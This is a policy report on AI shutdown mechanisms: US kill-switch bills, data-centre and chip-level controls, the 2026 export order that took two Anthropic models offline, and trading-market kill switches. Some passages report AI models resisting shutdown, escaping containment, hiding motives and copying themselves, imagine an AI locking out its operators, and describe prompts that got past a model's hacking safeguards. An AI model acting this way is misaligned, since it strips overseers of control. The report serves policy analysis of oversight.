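| The order expires | No date |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not pause the order. If DHS mistook one company's agent for another's, the wrongly targeted company could be offline for a week before the department had to respond, and the department could refuse by staying silent. The company could go to court sooner. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not forbid that, but nothing sets a deadline for the judges.

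The bill gives these rights only to the company. A newspaper whose account DHS had ordered the company to suspend could not petition under the bill, nor could a hospital that had lost its records software. Each would depend on the company to challenge the order, and a company with federal contracts might prefer not to.

The AI Kill Switch Act's lack of an expiry date for shutdowns is a larger weakness. The 2010 Senate bill on cyber emergencies at least required the president to renew the measures every 30 days. Under the Act, a company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to end a shutdown, even if the danger had passed months earlier.

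Fines would run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, $20 million would be about 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. For a company making $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue. If a shutdown stopped most of its sales, such a company could afford to defy the order for a while. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to sue, and a judge's order would probably be harder to ignore than the fine.

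Outsiders would see little of this. DHS would have to report each order and its reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require DHS to publish it. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and details that might help attackers, but it would also make it hard to discover whether DHS had shut down one company's agents but not another's with the same fault. A requirement to tell Congress about incidents that did not lead to an order would make such comparisons possible.

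### The bill's prospects and its rivals

In late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. If it did not become law by then, it would lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position to do so, because House Democrats had elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November.

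Another obstacle is a dispute over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models. As introduced, it would also bar states from adding their own obligations on those subjects. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan published an outline in November that moves towards this position, but the revised bill text had not followed.

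Moran's separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would speed up reporting. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a company might have to report the same event to two departments under two deadlines.

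Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way of shutting it down. The bill would let the company, not the government, decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

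The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits, but the bill looked unlikely to pass anyway. Kennedy told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found the same pessimism in both parties, although the heads of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown.

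Leaving the decision to the company removes the risk that a minister or president will misuse the switch. It also fits the containment failures of 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their tests once they understood what had happened. The companies found out too late, and neither Kennedy's switch nor Lieu's would have alerted them sooner. A government order matters when a company knows about the danger and keeps the model running, perhaps because it disputes the evidence or is unwilling to lose sales, but this did not happen in any of the 2026 cases.

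### Arguments about the American bills

On paper, Lieu's bill answers most of Klaassen and Frazier's questions about who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The Secretary gives the order, which can affect anything from one account to a whole system, and the company carries it out. The bill is weakest on "when", because its definition of loss of control would let the Secretary treat many ordinary malfunctions as incidents. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Such widespread fear makes officials more likely to act and the public less likely to object to a mistaken order.

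The CyberScoop article objects to the switch itself, calling it a backdoor, "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers would try to use. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the Clipper Chip gave the government access that it would not otherwise have had, whereas Lieu's bill does not give DHS a switch. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and an attacker who took over those servers could do the same, with or without the bill. Second, the flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994 let users disable the government's access and keep the encryption, so it is better evidence that people can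 evade a built-in control than that outsiders will seize it.

The security objection is more serious for systems that have no central off switch today. To comply with the bill, a company whose agent runs on a bank's or a power company's own machines might have to add a remote command that stops every copy at once. An attacker who stole the key to that command could shut down many customers' agents at the same time, which would be much harder without such a command.

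CyberScoop's article also raises the question of what foreign government would want American AI agents if Washington could have them shut down. Some European governments and companies already worry about this and are looking for alternatives. But the United States already has this power through export controls. In June 2026 it used them against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended the models for all customers until 1 July, as James reports in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Lieu's office cites the export-control order as a reason for the bill, which would create a process with a defined trigger and a right to go to court. Foreign customers might find this more predictable, but the bill would leave the export powers in place, so they would face both risks.

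Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects a reliable switch to increase trust. He compares it to brakes, which let people drive faster, and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for a switch the customer or the company controls. A bank might well pay more for an agent it can stop, but it has less reason to value a switch that a government can order someone else to use. The poll that Lieu's office quotes found 86 per cent support for requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability, but people who support that requirement may not want a cabinet secretary to be able to order a shutdown.

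The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by people who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, imagines an attack in which an AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. It argues that a kill switch would not fix this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It favours rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures instead.

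Their scenario exposes a gap in the bill, which requires companies to keep a shutdown capability but not to keep it out of the AI's reach. A switch that relied on the same servers and passwords as the AI would fail when the operators needed it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that models have already tried to disable shutdown mechanisms, hide their motives and copy themselves elsewhere. DHS could reduce the risk by requiring companies to use separate controls, as Howlett's design does, and to test them regularly.

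The danger to infrastructure depends on how many essential services rely on one model and have no substitute. If air traffic controllers used a model to route planes, shutting it down without warning could cause the kind of disaster the switch was meant to prevent. The bill's backup provisions address this, but only if DHS makes them compulsory. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to include terms for intervention in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires it. A hospital could use such a contract to get a warning period and a tested fallback.

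Better testing and secure design would prevent some incidents, but they don't replace the ability to stop a model that fails anyway. The Examiner's objection applies most strongly to a sudden, complete shutdown and much less to suspending one account or disabling one tool.

### Shutting down the data centre

A provider-level switch is no use when the provider refuses to act or when someone else is running the model. The next control point is the data centre. A British amendment would have provided for the emergency shutdown of data centres, but the government rejected it.

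A power over data centres covers AI systems that Lieu's bill does not. The operator can cut off a rented machine whether it runs a commercial model, a downloaded one or an escaped agent that opened an account under a false name. Nobody has to find the developer or obtain its help. But the operator usually knows more about who its customers are than about what they are running, so someone has to work out which machines to stop.

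Suppose a site has 200 customers and an escaped agent has rented machines as one of them. If investigators identify the account, the operator can disconnect it and leave the other 199 alone. If they know only that the agent is somewhere in the building, the government has to choose between waiting and shutting down the whole site, which might host a hospital's records and a bank's payment system. Cutting the site's network links but leaving the electricity on would stop attacks on outsiders and preserve the evidence. It would also be easier to reverse than cutting the power, although the hospital's records would be offline either way.

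Territory limits this power as it limits a national network block, because a British order would stop only machines in Britain.

Acting on individual chips could be more precise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid "operating license" to run, according to Axios. An authority could then let the licences of particular chips lapse. Like the chips Nitzberg described, these would stop by default, so a fault in the licensing system could also halt chips that a hospital depended on. The CyberScoop article makes a similar objection to the Chip Security Act, a separate American bill that it describes as a kill switch for chips.

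*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats computing power as the main point at which to stop AI development, and adds that a halt should preserve AI's benefits and allow a return to normal once it is safe. Closing whole data centres serves both aims poorly, but it makes sense as a last resort when nobody can trace an incident to a particular customer or machine.

### How these switches compare with a network block

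| Test | AI company stops the model | Data centre disconnects machines | Internet providers block traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | All users of the hosted model, in every country; no downloaded copies | Any model on the site; nothing elsewhere | Users or services in one country; the model keeps running |
| Precision | From one account to the whole model | From one customer to the whole site | Often hits other services at the same address |
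| Speed | Quick once the company knows which model to stop | Quick once someone has found the right machines | Quick to order, but the target can change address |
| Neutrality | Lieu's bill applies only above its thresholds, and one official decides | Depends on who can order it; other customers suffer too | Depends on who controls the blocklist; favours whoever can evade it |
| Reversibility | The company can restore access at once, if the Secretary or a court agrees | Customers have to restart and check their systems | Owners may not know about the block |

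For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a switch held by the developer is better than a network-level switch on every technical test. OpenAI could have shut down ChatGPT worldwide as easily as it withdrew the service from Italy.

The company's switch is no more neutral than one held by internet providers. The order under Lieu's bill would come from a political appointee, as an order to internet providers might. It would also be harder for outsiders to detect. They can measure a website block, as OONI did in Spain, but if DHS told a company to suspend 50 accounts, even the users might mistake the suspensions for routine enforcement of the terms of service.

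Open-weight models are the main gap in a provider-level switch, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Lieu's office reports that he argued for the bill on CNBC in August by pointing to hacks by "closed-weight models". A developer that also hosts its open model might come under the bill, but it could shut down only its own copy. Firms that host other people's models could also be covered, though the revenue threshold would exclude many of them. If three firms each earned $300 million from hosting the same open model, none would qualify, despite combined sales of $900 million. DHS must consider how companies release model weights when it updates its definitions, so it could bring more of these firms under the law.

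A network switch does little to stop someone from running a downloaded model at home, because they use no AI service that an internet provider could block. If the model runs on rented machines, disconnecting the customer's account at the data centre is more likely to work than trying to block each network address the model uses.

A network block is more clearly useful against a foreign company that hosts its own model and denies, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that local law applies to it. Lieu's bill does not exempt foreign companies, but a fine of $20 million a day is little threat to a firm with no American assets. If such a company's service were helping people in the United States to attack hospitals, blocking its site would make the service harder to use from there, except for attackers with a VPN.

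## Licences that work as a switch: the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Six weeks before Lieu introduced his bill, the US government used existing export controls to force Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable AI models. These controls require a licence to send certain goods and technology abroad. The Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter, and the company shut the models down itself, without any internet provider blocking traffic.

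### From the letter to the models' return

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June 2026. The two models share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to defend computer systems.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main terms. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal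 penalties but gave no reasons.

A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order covered a French student in Boston as well as a user in Paris, and it covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its other models available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both were off by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, though Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately.

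The models came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations.

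### The dispute over the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. One of these was Kimi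 K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that an American order to Anthropic could not affect.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers could check its claim by giving the same task to the other models. The government's case is harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the department makes such assessments.

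To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. According to 9to5Mac, citing Politico, Lutnick's final letter also mentions a commitment to report malicious activity. The government used the loss of access to obtain changes, as Italy did with its ban on ChatGPT, but these changes included commitments about future models.

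### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly.

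Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, so it fits poorly as a basis for refusing access to a Canadian.

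A more basic difficulty is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Three BIS opinions published between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the agency's controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

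The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of the answers (distillation), so access gradually gives away the technology. It could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first reply weak, because the regulations don't treat the mere possibility of laborious copying as a release. The second reply would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a poor fit for an order that covers every answer, including cooking recipes.

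No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the statute that normally lets people challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. That is harder to prove than an unreasonable decision.

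### Permission before use and interruption after it

A licence normally controls an activity before it begins, whereas a kill switch interrupts one already under way. A restaurant, for example, may need a licence to open, and an inspector may close it after customers fall ill. But if the city tells one open restaurant that it now needs a new licence, and does not issue one, the restaurant has to close just as quickly. Withdrawing its existing licence would have the same effect.

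The Commerce Department interrupted sales of Fable 5 by imposing a licence requirement that evening and granting no licence. The model had been on sale for three days without needing one.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, but export controls require only a risk, so Commerce could act before anyone used the model in an attack. The lower threshold also makes mistakes more likely, because officials have to predict harm rather than show that it has already happened.

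If a company needs a licence and officials don't answer, its service stays off, whereas a service shut down by a temporary order comes back if the order expires while officials are still arguing. Even after relenting on Mythos 5, Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirement's scope if circumstances changed and to revise the list of approved users "at any time".

The threat of a licence requirement can be enough to make developers cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. R Street notes that the order ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't use the scheme. OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers on 26 June after a request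 from the administration, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI may not have regarded the request as voluntary, because it had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight.

### American chips, European models and Chinese registration

Other licensing and market rules can also restrict AI, though most give the company more warning.

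| Rule | Who decides | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | The Secretary of Commerce | At once | Mainly to Commerce itself; narrow grounds in court |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | BIS, with other departments reviewing applications | In force four days after its release; each application can take months | Mainly within Commerce |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No fixed deadline | The EU's courts |
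| China's AI service rules | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Approval before launch; no fixed deadline | Administrative review, then the courts |

The American chip rule covers computing power rented over the internet. Chinese AI developers can't freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now require a licence if they are in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

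This rule is legally safer than the June order. A chip is a physical object that crosses a border, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to it without arguing that remote access is an export. The rule is also published and applies to a whole industry. But *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the bureau that grants the licences did not set the policy behind them.

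Chip licences can also let existing activity continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance issued in May on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules need not stop using chips they already had. Such a rule restricts only growth, so a regulator who wanted to use licences as a switch would have to remove that protection.

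The EU's AI Act does not require a licence to release a general-purpose model. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may first hold talks with the company and accept binding commitments instead. If the company refuses, the Commission can, after a hearing, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel or change the fine. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. This procedure is fairer to the company than Lutnick's letter was, but it is probably too slow for an agent that is already breaking into computers.

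China comes closest to combining a licence with a network block. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a service open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. If the service is foreign, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking gives the authorities a way to act against a company that ignores the regulator, as DeepSeek did in Italy. But the same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so officials can refuse or suspend a service for its politics as well as its safety.

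China's October 2026 export proposal takes the opposite approach from Lutnick's order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce would control 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would therefore treat setting up a restricted model on a server in Brazil as an export, but not answering a Brazilian's question from a server in China. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Exporters in China can generally request administrative review of a refusal.

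### Chips that stop without a licence

All these licences depend on a company obeying the law. Engineers have proposed building the licence into the chip instead, so that the chip stops when its licence runs out, much as some radio devices may not transmit without current permission. Nitzberg's chip, which needs a message every minute, is one version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and rates how close each is to working.

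The most detailed design that Ansari describes, by a researcher named Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew it, the chip produces a fresh random number, and the authority returns a licence with a digital signature that covers the number. The block checks the signature against a key the manufacturer permanently built into it. Because each request uses a new number, the owner can't reuse an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts its part of the circuitry and the chip fails.

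The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Spreading the blocks out would force an attacker to defeat many of them, but it also leaves them physically exposed. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed case that disables the chip if someone opens it. A gentler option would let an unlicensed chip run at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

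Some parts of a hardware off-switch already exist. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with signed software and can prove to a remote computer what software it is running. It also counts its own calculations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. No AI chip yet combines these parts into a switch that a government could rely on against a hostile owner. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing further research, and a version that requires several governments' approval as speculative.

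Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Work that began when Ansari published the paper in April 2026 would produce a useful switch between late 2031 and 2034. The switch would not affect chips already in use.

Designers would also have to choose how long each licence lasts. If licences lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly over the month, half the chips would still be running 15 days after an authority stopped renewing them, which is far too slow for an emergency. One-minute licences would let the authority stop every chip almost immediately, but a one-minute fault in the licensing system would stop them all too. A compromise would be long licences with a separate emergency command, though that command could be stolen like any other remote shutdown command.

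Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to chips that can be disabled remotely. A country that bought them would be giving the licensing authority the power to shut down its data centres, and many governments would refuse.

### How well the order worked as a switch

Because Anthropic switched the models off itself, the June order affected users in every country, and they couldn't use a VPN to regain access as Italians could in 2023. But the order didn't cover other models with similar abilities, so an attacker who wanted the kind of help described in Amazon's report could have used one of those.

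The order restricted the intended product but affected far more people than it targeted. Commerce wanted to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services, yet Anthropic had to cut off the whole public, including Americans whom the order did not cover and people defending computer systems. R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and called the order "an own goal". Anthropic could block fewer people next time by checking passports in advance, but then hundreds of millions of people might have to identify themselves to use a chatbot. As R Street points out, an American could still pass the answers to someone abroad.

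Anthropic complied within hours because it is an American company with a great deal to lose, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kessler told Congress that, unlike ordinary licence applications, "is informed" letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Skipping that step saved time, but it also left out officials who might have noticed that an order aimed at foreigners would shut out Americans too.

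The shutdown was technically easy to reverse, but doing so took more than two weeks of political negotiation, with no published test for what Anthropic had to do. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties, including Lieu, asked Commerce on 18 June what its criteria were and who in the administration would decide whether to restore access.

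The order may have lasting effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the shutdown reportedly renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, describes how strict controls on satellites, encryption and other products encouraged foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. If the same happens with AI, the US government will have fewer models left to control each time it uses this switch.

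### Favouritism and established firms

The order is weakest on neutrality. Commerce restricted one company's models although, by Anthropic's account, its competitors' models could do the same things. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, after this refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

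None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a regulator worried about hacking had reason to start with it. Commerce also lifted the order within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. The administration asked OpenAI to limit its new model too, although that was a request made before launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after launch.

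In August a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations of Anthropic, partly for violating the company's right to free speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the other. The judge had a published decision to review and heard from lawyers on both sides. A private letter that officials withdraw after 18 days is much harder to examine, and a court may never see it.

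Licensing can also favour particular customers. From 26 June, organisations on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their systems, while their competitors couldn't. Some restriction made sense for a model this good at hacking, and companies that run power grids or banks have a strong case for getting access first. But choosing organisations one by one invites the same favouritism as Iran's tiered internet.

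Established AI companies also have an advantage. Suppose that getting and keeping a licence costs $10 million a year in lawyers, testing and staff to work with officials. That would be about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. The start-up also couldn't easily match Anthropic's offer of dedicated research teams and computing power for the government.

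Large companies may also help write the test. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A common scale would make it harder for officials to treat similar failures differently, which would have helped Anthropic in June. But these companies sell AI services, and a standard based on their own safeguards could be hard for small competitors or open-weight developers to meet. Anthropic has invited other companies to join and wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

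In July Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Published criteria would let a company know before launch whether its model was likely to need a licence, and would let outsiders compare how officials treated competing companies. Commerce could still keep the details of a dangerous technique secret, because it would only have to state what level of danger triggers a licence requirement and apply that threshold to every company.

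## Kill switches in trading and radio: where regulators already rely on them

Regulators of stock markets and radio already publish limits of this kind, and machines apply them without waiting for an official. A broker's software rejects an order that is too large, and a powerful Wi-Fi router stops transmitting if it can't renew its permission. Both systems need a lot of setup before they work. In August 2012, one broker lost $460 million in 45 minutes because it had left part of its system without proper controls.

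### The broker as gatekeeper

Only members can send orders to a stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a broker that is a member. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under it. By 2009, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use this identifier to send orders straight to the exchange, with no checks on the way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice in 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which set out the ban, cites an estimate that such "naked" access made up 38 per cent of daily share trading. It gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

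Under the new rule, 15c3-5, brokers must check orders before they reach the exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. For example, a customer with a $1 million limit who had already used $950,000 couldn't place another order for $100,000. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so customers can't loosen them. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

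The American rule filters orders one at a time, while European law also requires a kill switch. RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's main financial markets law, MiFID II, covers firms that trade by algorithm. Its Article 12, *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so it can withdraw one program's orders and leave the rest. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the firm doesn't need a single button to do it.

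This switch cancels unfilled orders. It doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty program could keep sending new orders until the firm disconnected it or a filter rejected them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to Power Peg, a program that the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it could stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg.

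In late July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old program, Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, that signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, Power Peg couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks during the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

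Knight had several chances to stop it. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy.

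Knight also had no procedure telling engineers when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would probably have prevented most of Knight's loss.

The market access rule had applied to Knight for over a year by then. Knight's compliance department had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering that the order-sending software might malfunction. When leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed that fault but didn't check more widely. A legal duty to have a kill switch, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's, could fail in the same way if nobody independent tests the switch.

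In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting the SEC's findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost the firm.

### Stopping one firm or the whole market

Exchanges have switches of their own, some for a single firm and some for everyone.

| Mechanism | Who operates it | What sets it off | What stops |
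|---|---|---|---|
| Order filter | Broker | An order breaks a preset limit | That order |
| Firm's kill switch | Trading firm | The firm decides there is an emergency | Any or all of its waiting orders |
| Exchange's kill switch | Exchange | A firm can't cancel its own orders, duplicates appear by mistake, or the exchange or regulator suspends a firm | The waiting orders of one firm or client |
| Trading halt | Exchanges, under published rules | A sharp price movement | Everyone's trading in one stock or the whole market |

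The exchange's kill switch comes from a companion European standard, reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index also normally triggers an automatic 15-minute halt in all share trading.

A trading halt triggered by price moves is a poor substitute for a firm's own kill switch. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake. In 75 of them, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and the price moved by more than 5 per cent. It affected the other 79 less, so a price trigger could have missed many of them while Knight kept losing money. Any halt that was triggered would also have stopped every other investor from trading that stock.

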